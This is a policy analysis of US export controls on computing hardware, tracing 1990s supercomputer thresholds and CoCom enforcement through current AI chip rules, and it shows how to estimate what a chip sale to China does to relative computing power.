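They set the lower limit by looking at which computers countries of concern could already build, and which Western ones had become too common to track. They judged the latter by a computer's size and price, the number sold, the number of dealers, and how easily a buyer could upgrade it. In mid-1995 the lower limit was 4,000–5,000 MTOPS. Above it, they found two groups of military uses. One started at around 7,000 MTOPS and was mostly research and weapons design. The other started at around 10,000 and included battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles. A threshold of 6,000, for instance, would have passed the test.

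The range was narrowing, however. Goodman and colleagues expected the lower limit to reach about 7,500 MTOPS by 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000. By then buyers would be able to get enough computing power for both groups of uses without a licence, and only more demanding work could justify a threshold. They recommended annual reviews. Three years later CISAC's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, a follow-up from the same Stanford research centre, found that hardware controls were still viable but much weaker.

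GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) was sceptical of the 1995 study, chiefly because the study gave no empirical evidence that machines below its lower limit were uncontrollable. The study said that tracking was too expensive but never calculated the cost, and it put the number of machines that becomes hard to track at anywhere from 200 to several thousand. It also did not assess what countries of concern could do with the computers, although the government had asked for this. GAO found that such countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. This finding weakens the argument that foreign rivals would replace American sellers. It weakens the study's other argument less, that American computers would leak through resellers and second-hand sales, but the study most needed figures to support that argument.

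The government raised the threshold anyway, and kept raising it. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a Congressional Research Service report by McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), traces most of the changes:

| Date | Licence required above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers in China, Russia and other countries of concern; 2,000 for their military and weapons buyers |
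| July 1999 | 12,300 for the civilian buyers |
| 2000 | 20,000, then 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 |

That is nearly a thousandfold increase in ten years, or about one doubling a year. Much of it was hard to avoid. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer was rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1996 rule many office machines would have needed a licence for export to Moscow. But GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) pointed out that when President Clinton reported to Congress on the July 1999 increase, he did not assess how military use of the newly decontrolled computers would affect American security. GAO later testified to what is now the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that officials had relied on manufacturers' expectations about their next mass-produced processors, not on actual sales.

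A single number also became a worse guide to what a buyer could do, because buyers could add processors to a machine after delivery or link many small computers into a cluster that did the work of a large one. The same problem arises with AI chips, which is one reason the current rules for them depend on more than a chip's speed.

### Russian laboratories and the 1998 act

The 1996 change also moved much of the screening from officials to sellers. An exporter could ship computers rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to China or Russia without a licence if it judged that the buyer was civilian. Computer licences fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in 1997.

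The new system soon failed in Russia. In autumn 1996 Silicon Graphics, a Californian computer maker, sold four machines without a licence to Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's two nuclear weapons design laboratories. The other, Arzamas-16, also obtained IBM computers without a licence, after Washington had refused to approve several sales for nuclear-related work. GAO counts 17 IBM computers, while McLoughlin and Fergusson count 16. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. Silicon Graphics did not plead guilty until 2003, and paid $1 million in criminal fines and $182,000 in civil penalties. The United States wanted the IBM machines back, but after two years of talks Russia agreed only to move them from the weapons facility to a commercial computing centre in the same closed city.

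A weapons research institute of China's People's Liberation Army obtained a Sun Microsystems computer through a Hong Kong distributor. The computer returned to the United States in November 1997. The defence act for fiscal 1998, which took effect the same month, required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a country of concern. Commerce, Defense, State, Energy and the arms control agency then had ten days to object. If any of them did, the exporter needed a licence.

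GAO's *Export Controls*, a separate report from September 1999, tracked the first 938 notifications. Agencies let 828 go ahead and objected to 101. Nine of the objections concerned buyers that had already received powerful computers without a licence, so sellers had missed some customers that officials considered risky. Of the 101 resulting licence applications, Commerce approved 16, denied six and returned 79 without a decision, which in practice blocked those sales. Some exporters avoided the procedure by substituting a computer rated just below 2,000 MTOPS.

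The act also required Commerce to check every such computer after delivery. In the first year, American firms exported 390, and officials completed checks on 104. China received 191, of which officials had checked one. The Chinese government had refused visits on grounds of sovereignty until it agreed to terms in June 1998, and it still would not allow them for the 105 machines shipped before then. Another 82 arrived after the agreement but without the Chinese end-user certificate it called for, because Commerce had not yet made exporters obtain one.

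All 104 completed checks were favourable, but an unfinished one found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user. During a visit, an official recorded the computer's serial number, asked whether the owner had upgraded it and whether anyone used it remotely, and looked for signs of military work. GAO concluded that a visit could confirm where a computer was but gave only limited evidence of how it was being used. By January 2002 the backlog was about 700 inspections, some for computers no longer advanced enough to control.

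### Whether CoCom worked

CoCom closed in 1994 because its members could not agree on which countries to restrict exports to after the Cold War. Members of its replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, consult one another and report their sales, but none can veto another's exports.

Goodman and colleagues thought that CoCom's controls on high-performance computers had been "effective beyond reasonable expectations", with few known cases of a hostile country covertly obtaining and using one. McLoughlin and Fergusson point to the poor state of Soviet-bloc technology when the bloc collapsed, but this is weaker evidence because Soviet industry had plenty of other problems. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee pursuing the same IBM computer. Some of the Soviet lag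 was therefore due to waste and would have existed even without an embargo.

There is also good evidence that the Soviets evaded CoCom's controls. By American estimates from the 1980s, they had illicitly acquired some 30,000 pieces of equipment since the late 1970s. Their main family of mainframe computers copied IBM's. Galeev and Sastry nevertheless conclude that CoCom broadly worked. The two views are compatible if they refer to different goods. Supercomputers were large, rare and sold by a handful of suppliers who knew their customers, so a buyer could hardly get one secretly. Smaller computers and machine tools came from many firms and could pass through many intermediaries, and just eight machine tools for making submarine propellers may have been enough to do harm.

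AI chips have features of both, since few companies make them but many resellers handle them. Smuggling a few dozen chips is probably easier than smuggling a Cray supercomputer, but a few dozen are not enough to train a large model. Export controls could therefore still keep a buyer short of computing power even if some chips are smuggled, provided that the number stays small compared with what the buyer needs.

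China is harder to hold back with export controls than the Soviet Union was. Soviet computers rarely sold even elsewhere in the Eastern bloc, so their manufacturers earned little abroad to pay for better ones. Chinese technology companies sell around the world and have a huge market at home. China can also hire specialists in the controlled technology, including people from ASML and TSMC. The Soviet Union rarely gained such specialists, though two American engineers, Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, defected and helped build its computers.

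Chinese retaliation may matter most, because it can hurt the allies whose help Washington needs. During the Cold War, Western chipmakers did not depend on Soviet suppliers, but they and their customers now need Chinese minerals. In December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers. China also dominates the refining of rare earths, which are used in magnets for electric motors and many weapons. CoCom's members disagreed for decades about giving up sales to the East, and a government that joins controls on China today may also lose some of its supplies.

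## Calculating how a sale changes relative computing power

The effect of a chip sale depends mainly on its size. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, contrasts sales to China of a few hundred thousand chips of the H200's class with sales of several million. The H200 is Nvidia's H100 with more and faster memory, and since January 2026 BIS has reviewed applications to sell it to China case by case. To calculate the effect of either volume, an official has to add up each country's computing power, work out the ratio with and without the sale, and convert the change into a unit that is easier to judge, usually months.

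### Counting in H100-equivalents

Analysts count computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e). The usual method compares peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains:

H100e = number of chips × (chip's 8-bit speed ÷ H100's 8-bit speed)

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, converts chip counts into H100 equivalents (H100e). By its method, a million of Google's TPU v7 chips equal 2.3 million H100e. Nvidia slowed down its H20 chip to comply with the export rules and probably sold 1.5 million of them in China, which equal only about 224,000 H100e.

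A chip's value in H100e depends on how its speed is measured. Nvidia's B300, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100 and H200, counts as 2.3 H100e in 8-bit arithmetic. It counts as 3.4 H100e by TPP, which gives credit for 4-bit arithmetic that the B300 can do and the H100 cannot. Epoch uses 8-bit speeds in its estimates of chip ownership and TPP when it compares Huawei's output with Nvidia's, so combining the two sets of figures requires care.

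ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by a newsletter on Chinese technology in spring 2026, adds up China's supply from four sources:

| Source | Best estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Diverted chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
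| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue, and the figure for remote access is the least reliable. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that cloud providers do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, if they track it at all. Epoch's best estimate for diverted chips is higher, at 660,000. A companion article also reached about 2.8 million by working backwards from the computing power that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. ChinaTalk admits, however, that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

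Later estimates are higher. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, puts China's total at 4.6 million H100e and expects 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that, on IFP's count, remote access makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply and diverted chips another fifth. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from November 2026, puts remote access at only a fifth of the total. But it estimates that rented clusters provide a third of the computing power China can use to train the most advanced models, about 1.2 million H100e, because rented chips tend to be in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones.

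Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The ratio is about seven to one. The estimate is based on where the chips are located, so a cluster in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents counts toward neither country's share.

The gap in new production is much wider. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, worth 880,000 H100e, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, worth 23 million. Huawei's output would then be just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the edge of the error margins. IFP expects Huawei to produce only 1–2% as much as the United States, according to the Hudson Institute, another think tank. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) puts Huawei near 2% of Nvidia over 2025–2027, according to WireScreen's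 *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a briefing from a company that researches corporate ownership. The difference between 2% and 4% is small relative to Nvidia's output, but it doubles the estimate of Huawei's, and China's own supply affects the result more than anything else in the calculation.

### The ratio with and without the sale

Let A be the computing power that American companies receive in a year, C what China would receive without the sale, and X the amount sold. If the exported chips add to the world's supply, the ratio after the sale is

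A ÷ (C + X)

If American customers would otherwise have had every one of those chips, it is

(A − X) ÷ (C + X)

This example sets A at 16 million H100e and C at 0.8 million, round numbers close to the estimates for 2026. An H200 counts as one H100e because its extra memory does not make its arithmetic faster. The low volume is 300,000 chips. The high volume is 2 million because, according to Carnegie, IFP estimated that China would probably buy more than that in a year without restrictions.

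| Sale | Ratio if the chips are extra | Ratio if Americans lose them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| 300,000 H200s | 14.5 | 14.3 |
| 2 million H200s | 5.7 | 5.0 |

Most of the change in the ratio comes from the increase in China's supply. The larger sale reduces American companies' new supply by at most an eighth, but it gives China three and a half times as much as it would have had.

The effect is smaller relative to China's whole stock. Two million H200s would add about 43% to IFP's figure of 4.6 million. The stock is the better basis for judging a single licence, because a developer can keep using chips it bought earlier, while the yearly supply is better for judging a lasting policy. However, the stock and the yearly supply quickly converge. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*,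 and at that rate about 60% of all computing power ever sold is less than a year old.

Both formulas assume that American chip sales do not change how many chips Huawei makes and sells. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) defends this assumption by arguing that Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet Chinese demand anyway, and that Beijing will reserve part of the market for Huawei through purchasing rules and limits on foreign chips. The assumption seems right for 2026 but is less certain for later years, when factories that Huawei's suppliers finance from today's sales would be in production.

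The formulas also take X to be whatever Washington allows, but sales depend on China's government too. It has in effect blocked imports of the H200 to make companies buy Chinese chips, according to Hindustan Times, although a large number of H200s are said to be in storage in Hong Kong. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a Chinese debate over buying foreign chips, in which one camp wants the best available so that Chinese AI does not fall further behind. Until that camp wins, BIS could license 2 million chips with little effect on the ratio.

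### When chips are scarce

The January 2026 rule requires an exporter to show that a sale to China does not come at the expense of American customers. BIS did not say how to test this, so the Institute for Progress proposed a method. American buyers lose out if they would have bought the exported chips themselves, or if the factory capacity used to make those chips would have produced comparable or better ones for them.

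IFP found only weak public evidence that selling existing H200s at current prices would deprive anyone in the United States of chips. Making new H200s could reduce production of Blackwell chips, however, because the two compete for much of the same memory, silicon and packaging capacity. The same amount of silicon provides fairly similar 8-bit computing power in either chip, since a B300 has two large processor dies to the H200's one and does 2.3 times the work. But the shortage may be in memory or packaging instead. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains how to convert chip volumes into the amount of each input they require, which an official could use to find the one that limits production.

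The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) goes further than IFP and says that every chip exported to competitors such as China is one fewer for American companies and democratic allies. This is roughly true of new chips when factories are at full capacity, but not of unsold H200s in a warehouse. Scarcity also makes only a modest difference to the ratio in the example above, which falls to 5.0 after the larger sale if chips are scarce and to 5.7 if they are not. The scarcity argument is therefore stronger when it is about longer waits for American customers than when it is about the balance with China.

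### Published scenarios

The most detailed public scenarios for H200 sales are nine that IFP worked out in December 2025, just before the Trump administration decided to allow exports. IFP estimated that with no exports and no diversion, the United States would get 21 times as much of the computing power made in 2026 as China if AI companies kept to 8-bit arithmetic, or 49 times as much if they could make full use of the 4-bit arithmetic on Blackwell chips. Unlimited H200 sales would reduce the advantage to between 1.3 and 4.0 times with 8-bit arithmetic, or between 2.1 and 6.7 times with 4-bit.

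IFP assumed that Chinese buyers would spend as much on H200s as they would have on Blackwell chips, with up to $15 billion in government subsidies, but would get only 70% as much computing power for their money. A training system built from H200s would cost about 50% more than an equally fast one built from B300s. IFP thinks older chips matter because, if they are cheap enough, buyers can make up for their lower speed by using more of them.

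The Institute for Progress's earlier scenarios covered the B30A, a Blackwell chip for the Chinese market with about half the performance of a B300 at about half the price. A system built from B30As would cost only 20% more than an equally fast B300 system. The institute estimated that B30A sales would cut the American advantage in computing power from 31 times to less than 4. In the most aggressive scenario, in which other American companies also sold comparable chips, China would have 1.1 times as much computing power as the United States.

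The low ends of these ranges are better read as limits than as forecasts. On the round numbers used above, a ratio of 4.0 would require selling about 3.2 million H200s. A ratio of 1.3 would require selling about 6.5 million, even if every chip sold meant one fewer for American buyers. Epoch expects Nvidia to make only 5.9 million accelerators of all kinds in 2026, though an H200 needs less silicon than most of them.

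Comparing IFP's cases also slightly exaggerates the effect of exports. Its H200 scenarios include some diverted Blackwell chips, but its starting point of 21–49 times includes none, so part of the fall comes from diversion that might happen anyway. A fairer starting point would include the diversion expected without legal sales, which could well be higher than in the H200 scenarios because legal H200s would give Chinese buyers less reason to smuggle.

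When IFP wrote, it was unclear how much weight to give the 4-bit figures, and experts told it that AI companies were not yet using 4-bit arithmetic in a way that sped up training. If that has changed, the 8-bit scenarios understate the American lead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calls the H200 far more powerful than any other AI chip that American firms sell to China, with more than six times the processing performance of the H20. That comparison shows how much a Chinese buyer's options improved, but calculating the change in the balance between the countries also requires the sales volume.

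### Turning a ratio into months

Suppose the computing power behind the largest training runs grows by a factor g each year, and one side has k times less than the other. After t years the trailing side will have gᵗ times what it has now. It reaches the leader's present level when gᵗ = k, so its lag in years is

t = ln(k) ÷ ln(g)

With k = 4 and g = 5, this gives 1.39 ÷ 1.61 = 0.86 years, or about 10 months. The formula assumes that both sides grow at the same rate and put the same share of their computing power into their largest run.

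Applied to the example, a ratio of 20 means a lag of about 22 months and a ratio of 5.7 means 13, so the sale of 2 million H200s is worth about nine months to China. If Americans lose those chips, the figure is about ten. When the chips are extra, A cancels out of the difference:

months gained = 12 × ln((C + X) ÷ C) ÷ ln(g)

Unless supply is scarce, an official can therefore estimate the time a sale gives away without knowing American computing power. The estimate depends on the factor by which the sale multiplies China's supply, so it matters a great deal whether that supply is counted as yearly supply or total stock. Measured against the total stock of 4.6 million, the same 2 million chips give away less than three months. Advocates on both sides could quote correct calculations that differ by a factor of three.

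The lag is also sensitive to g. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, which is growth by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Developers can make training compute grow faster than that by lengthening their training runs, but only for a while. If g fell to 2.5, a fourfold disadvantage would mean a lag of 18 months instead of 10.

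ChinaTalk claims that the November 2026 rule on remote access adds six months of lead. If China lost the third of its frontier training capacity that it rents, k would rise by half. That would add three months to the lag if g is 5, and a little over five months if g is 2.5. Six months is possible, but only if growth is slow, or if China loses more than a third of its capacity because the rented part would have kept growing. The rule would also have to stop nearly all the renting, but BIS plans to consider licences case by case.

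Algorithmic progress separately reduces the computing needed to reach a given capability. Published estimates of this reduction include factors of 3 and 6 a year. With k = 4, the formula gives 15 months and 9 months, respectively. This is how long a developer would take to match today's leading model through better methods alone, if its computing power never grew. The 10 months from the earlier calculation is the time until the trailing side has as much computing power as the leader has today, whatever methods it uses.

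In practice, computing power and methods improve at the same time. If computing power grows fivefold a year, methods improve threefold, and both sides learn new methods at the same moment, the combined rate is 15-fold a year and the fourfold disadvantage amounts to a lag of about six months. If methods improve sixfold a year, the lag is about five months. An official who wants to know when China will have a model as good as today's best American one should use the combined rate, but that rate understates the lag if American companies keep their best methods secret.

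### What the calculation leaves out

A country's total computing power can be a poor guide to the largest training run a developer there can carry out. China's computing power is spread over many developers and tends to be prone to defects, which makes large training runs harder but not impossible, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A sale of 300,000 H200s to one developer at one site could do more for Chinese training than a sale of the same number to fifty buyers, even though both would change relative computing power by the same amount.

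The totals also don't show differences between companies. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have stockpiled large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips, according to Hindustan Times, while smaller developers such as Moonshot have fewer alternatives. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said that the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power.

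Much American and Chinese computing power is not used to train models. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e in 2025 and used roughly half of it for research and training and half to serve users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to the leading developers, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. American companies have far more users to serve than Chinese ones, so the ratio of American to Chinese computing power is probably smaller for training than in total.

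Inference, or running a trained model for users, also depends heavily on memory bandwidth, the speed at which data move between the memory and the processor, which H100e does not measure. The H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e, yet ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for inference. Huawei also looks stronger when chips are compared by memory bandwidth. Epoch estimates that Huawei's Ascend 950DT, at an assumed price of $20,000, may offer as much memory bandwidth per dollar as the B300, while offering less than a third as much arithmetic.

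Analysts disagree about how far the H200 trails Blackwell chips in inference. Nvidia has advertised a 30-fold advantage for the GB200 system, which closely links 72 Blackwell chips. IFP divided this by 2 because few companies were using 4-bit arithmetic at scale, by 3.5 because buyers might be able to link H200s more closely than Nvidia assumed, and by 2.5 because H200s are cheaper. That left an advantage of 1.7 times per dollar. If buyers could not link H200s more closely, IFP estimated the advantage for large models at 2.5 to 5 times.

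A newer Epoch inference index estimates how many simultaneous requests a chip can handle when AI agents work with long documents or conversations. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian trade-press account of the index, reports that a GB300 scores eight times as high as an H200. Dividing by IFP's price ratio of 2.5 gives about 3.2, which is within IFP's less favourable range. However, the index calculates potential output, and when Epoch checked it against the Chinese model Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half the predicted output. IFP's suggestion of near parity now looks too generous to the H200 for this kind of work, so H200 sales would help China less in running agents than in training.

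Software has the opposite effect. Huawei's programming tools are much less mature than Nvidia's, so Epoch thinks Huawei's chips achieve less in practice than their H100e rating implies. That would make C too high, and a given number of Nvidia chips would multiply China's useful supply by more than the formula suggests. Power probably makes less difference. By IFP's figures, H200 servers use about 50% more electricity than B300 servers for the same 8-bit performance, but Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, judges that China has been catching up fastest in software and electricity supply.

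Chinese developers can also learn from American models directly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This saves some of the work of discovering how to produce those outputs. IFP estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's training compute, which should mean a lead of about 13 months, close to the 12 months that the combined rate of 15 gives. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* notes that the measured gap is only about six and a half months, and IFP attributes most of the difference to distillation. That may be right, but a fourfold real disadvantage in training would produce the same gap without distillation. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the gains in Kimi K3. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin's publication that limits on distillation would mainly slow updates to existing models, while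 limits on remote computing would affect the large initial training runs behind new ones. If he is right, an official cannot simply add the months of lead lost to distillation to those lost to a chip sale, because they fall at different stages of a model's development.

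## Deciding which chips need a licence

A licence requirement has to describe chips by properties that a seller can look up and an official can check. Product names would not work for long, because a maker can sell much the same chip under a new name. BIS therefore sets numerical limits, and Nvidia responded to each of the first two sets of limits with chips that fell just outside them.

### How BIS measures a chip

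The main measure is TPP, a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second times the bit length of the numbers. By industry convention, multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total counts as two operations. The H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The H100 is half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit, but the bit length is twice as long, so the score is the same. Newer chips can score differently at different bit lengths. The B300 can do about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 36,000, or about 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations, which gives 54,000. The higher score counts, so the B300's score is 54,000.

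The definition needs care because makers advertise speed in several ways. Nvidia also quotes a figure for the H100 that is twice as high, for "sparse" tables in which the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security told exporters to ignore sparse figures and use the highest speed the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. It set the bit length by the longest number going into or coming out of an operation, so multiplying two 8-bit numbers to get a 32-bit answer could arguably count as 32-bit work and quadruple the score. One company complained that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation". The Bureau agreed that the calculation was ambiguous and rewrote it in October 2023 so that the bit length depends only on the numbers being multiplied.

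The same rewrite introduced a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The H100 has an area of 814 mm², so its density is about 19.4. Only processor silicon with modern, three-dimensional transistors counts towards the area. Otherwise a maker could lower the density by attaching a large piece of cheap silicon with older transistors.

This table uses Nvidia's published maximum speeds for the server versions of its chips. The density of the B300 is approximate.

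| Chip | TPP | Density | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | When China sales first needed a licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 | August 2022 letter, then October 2022 rule |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | August 2022 letter, then October 2022 rule |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 | October 2023 rule |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | October 2023 rule |
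| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | April 2025 letter |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | From launch |
| B300 | 54,000 | 34 | 1,800 | 8,000 | From launch |

### The first line and the chips made to avoid it

In August 2022 the government told Nvidia and AMD by letter that their best chips now needed a licence for China. Such a letter binds only the company that receives it. *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Kendler, 2022) is the text of a briefing by the Commerce official in charge of export licensing. It includes a question about computer makers, which built the same chips into servers but had received no letters. Kendler replied that the new October rule now applied.

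That rule required a licence only for a chip that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. BIS seems to have chosen both thresholds to fit the A100, Nvidia's main data-centre chip before the H100, which scored 4,992 and had a link speed of 600 gigabytes a second. Testing for both made technical sense because training needs fast arithmetic and fast links, but it meant Nvidia could avoid the licence requirement by falling below either threshold. Nvidia cut the link speed to 400 gigabytes a second, kept the arithmetic speed the same, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800.

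The slower link did less harm than BIS had presumably hoped, because engineers can arrange for chips to exchange one set of results while they calculate the next. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. By October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that chips outside the 2022 limits could offer "nearly comparable" training capability, and it dropped the link condition. The new limits combined TPP with density:

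| TPP | Stricter tier | Lower tier |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any density | – |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | Density of 5.92 or more | Density from 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | Density of 5.92 or more | Density from 3.2 to 5.92 |
| Below 1,600 | – | – |

Under the rule, an exporter could send lower-tier chips to China without a licence if it notified BIS first and BIS raised no objection within 25 days.

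BIS added density to stop buyers from replacing one powerful chip with several small ones. Without it, a maker could escape the stricter tier by cutting the H100 design into four chips, each with a TPP of 3,958, which is below 4,800. But each chip would have a quarter of the area as well as a quarter of the speed, so its density would still be 19.4 and it would stay in the stricter tier. The maker would have to cut the design into ten pieces to get the TPP of each below 1,600. If the memory were divided equally too, each piece would have 8 gigabytes, and it would take 250 of them just to hold the trillion-parameter model described earlier, compared with 25 H100s.

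The density limits also force a maker to waste silicon. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 avoids both tiers only if its area exceeds 1,500 mm² (2,400 ÷ 1.6), nearly twice the largest single piece that current lithography machines can print. A chip with a TPP just below 2,400 needs only about 750 mm². Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, used the same 814 mm² piece of silicon as the H100, with most of the arithmetic disabled. Its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold.

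### Why memory bandwidth came in

The H20 was weak for training but strong for inference, because it kept the H100's fast link and had faster memory. To generate text, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each new token. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each, or 70 gigabytes. An H100 can read them all about 48 times a second (3,350 gigabytes per second ÷ 70 gigabytes) and an H20 about 57 times, so a single user would get answers about a fifth faster from the H20. The calculations for generating this text would use less than 3% of the H20's computing capacity.

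When several users share a chip, it can read the model's parameters once for all of them, but it must do more arithmetic for each additional user. On these figures, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 users, and the H100 overtakes it at about 44. With 300 users, the H100 is nearly seven times as fast. Real systems are slower than these figures suggest, and long conversations add more data to read, which favours the H20.

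Training is more like serving many users at once. The text is known in advance, so the chip can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the parameters, and arithmetic is the main constraint. But the distinction has weakened because developers now train models partly by having them write many attempts at a problem and reinforcing the successful ones. Writing these attempts benefits from fast memory.

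The United States controlled high-bandwidth memory first. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) gave companies until 31 December to comply with the new licence requirement. It applies to memory stacks whose bandwidth density, or bandwidth divided by area, exceeds 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A stack of HBM3, the type in the H100, reaches roughly 7, and even much older types exceed 2. An exception allows some sales of stacks below 3.3, under conditions.

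The control on advanced memory, aimed at Chinese chipmakers, did not apply to memory already mounted beside a processor, because BIS classifies the combined package as a processor. From January 2025, a Korean company needed a licence to send bare stacks of advanced memory to China, while Nvidia could still send an H20 processor with 96 gigabytes of it attached without one.

In April 2025 the government closed that gap with another letter. Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. Such letters take effect at once, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had earlier defended quick changes by arguing that six months' notice would let Chinese buyers stockpile. The sudden change left Nvidia with H20s and parts it could no longer sell, for which it took a $4.5 billion charge.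 In July the government reversed course and said that it would grant licences, and in August President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of the revenue from those sales.

### The two ceilings of January 2026

A chip qualifies for case-by-case review under the January 2026 rule only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, within half a percent of the limit, so the bureau again seems to have chosen numbers to fit existing products. The B300 exceeds both limits.

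The design improves on that of 2022 because a chip must now fall below both limits to get the easier review. In 2022, falling below either one was enough to escape control. Memory counts towards the bandwidth total whether or not it sits in the same package, unless the maker has already counted it as part of the chip's link speed, so moving it further away does not lower the total. An independent American laboratory must also test samples before each shipment, so officials no longer have to rely on the maker's published specifications.

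Makers may also no longer be able to design chips to fit the export limits. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), only chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out are eligible, which excludes designs made solely for export. A new chip for China with half the speed of an H200 would therefore still face a presumption of denial, even though the H200 itself would not. BIS apparently accepted this result so that makers would stop designing chips around each new limit.

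### Fixed and moving lines

A fixed limit becomes stricter as chips improve. A chip that scores just under 4,800 has 96% of the A100's score, but only 30% of the H100's and 9% of the B300's. This fits Kendler's 2022 statement that the United States would no longer settle for a "relative" advantage and wanted as large a lead as possible.

The alternative is to set the limit at a fraction of the best chip's performance. At 30%, the limit would have been about 4,750 when the H100 was the best chip, almost exactly the 2022 limit. With the B300 as the best chip, it would be about 16,200, just high enough to allow the H200. A supporter of H200 sales could therefore say that the January 2026 rule only restored the original gap between the limit and the best chip. But the 16,200 figure uses the B300's 4-bit performance. Using its 8-bit performance, the limit would be 10,800, and the H200 would be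 well over it.

A fixed line eventually covers ordinary products, as the MTOPS limits did in the 1990s when they reached office computers. It also serves little purpose if the buyer can get something better at home. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in 2023 that it had meant to control key items that China did not make for itself. Huawei's Ascend 910C scores roughly 12,000, far above the 4,800 line, so on performance alone that reason no longer applies to chips of the A100's class. It does still apply while Huawei makes so few chips. BIS could reasonably tie its reviews of the line to the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories produce, which would be a better guide than the performance of their best model.

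### Single chips and whole systems

A limit on single chips is easy to apply because the seller knows which chip it is selling. But Goodman and colleagues' test for a threshold gives no clear answer for a single accelerator, because a military laboratory can use a thousand weaker ones instead.

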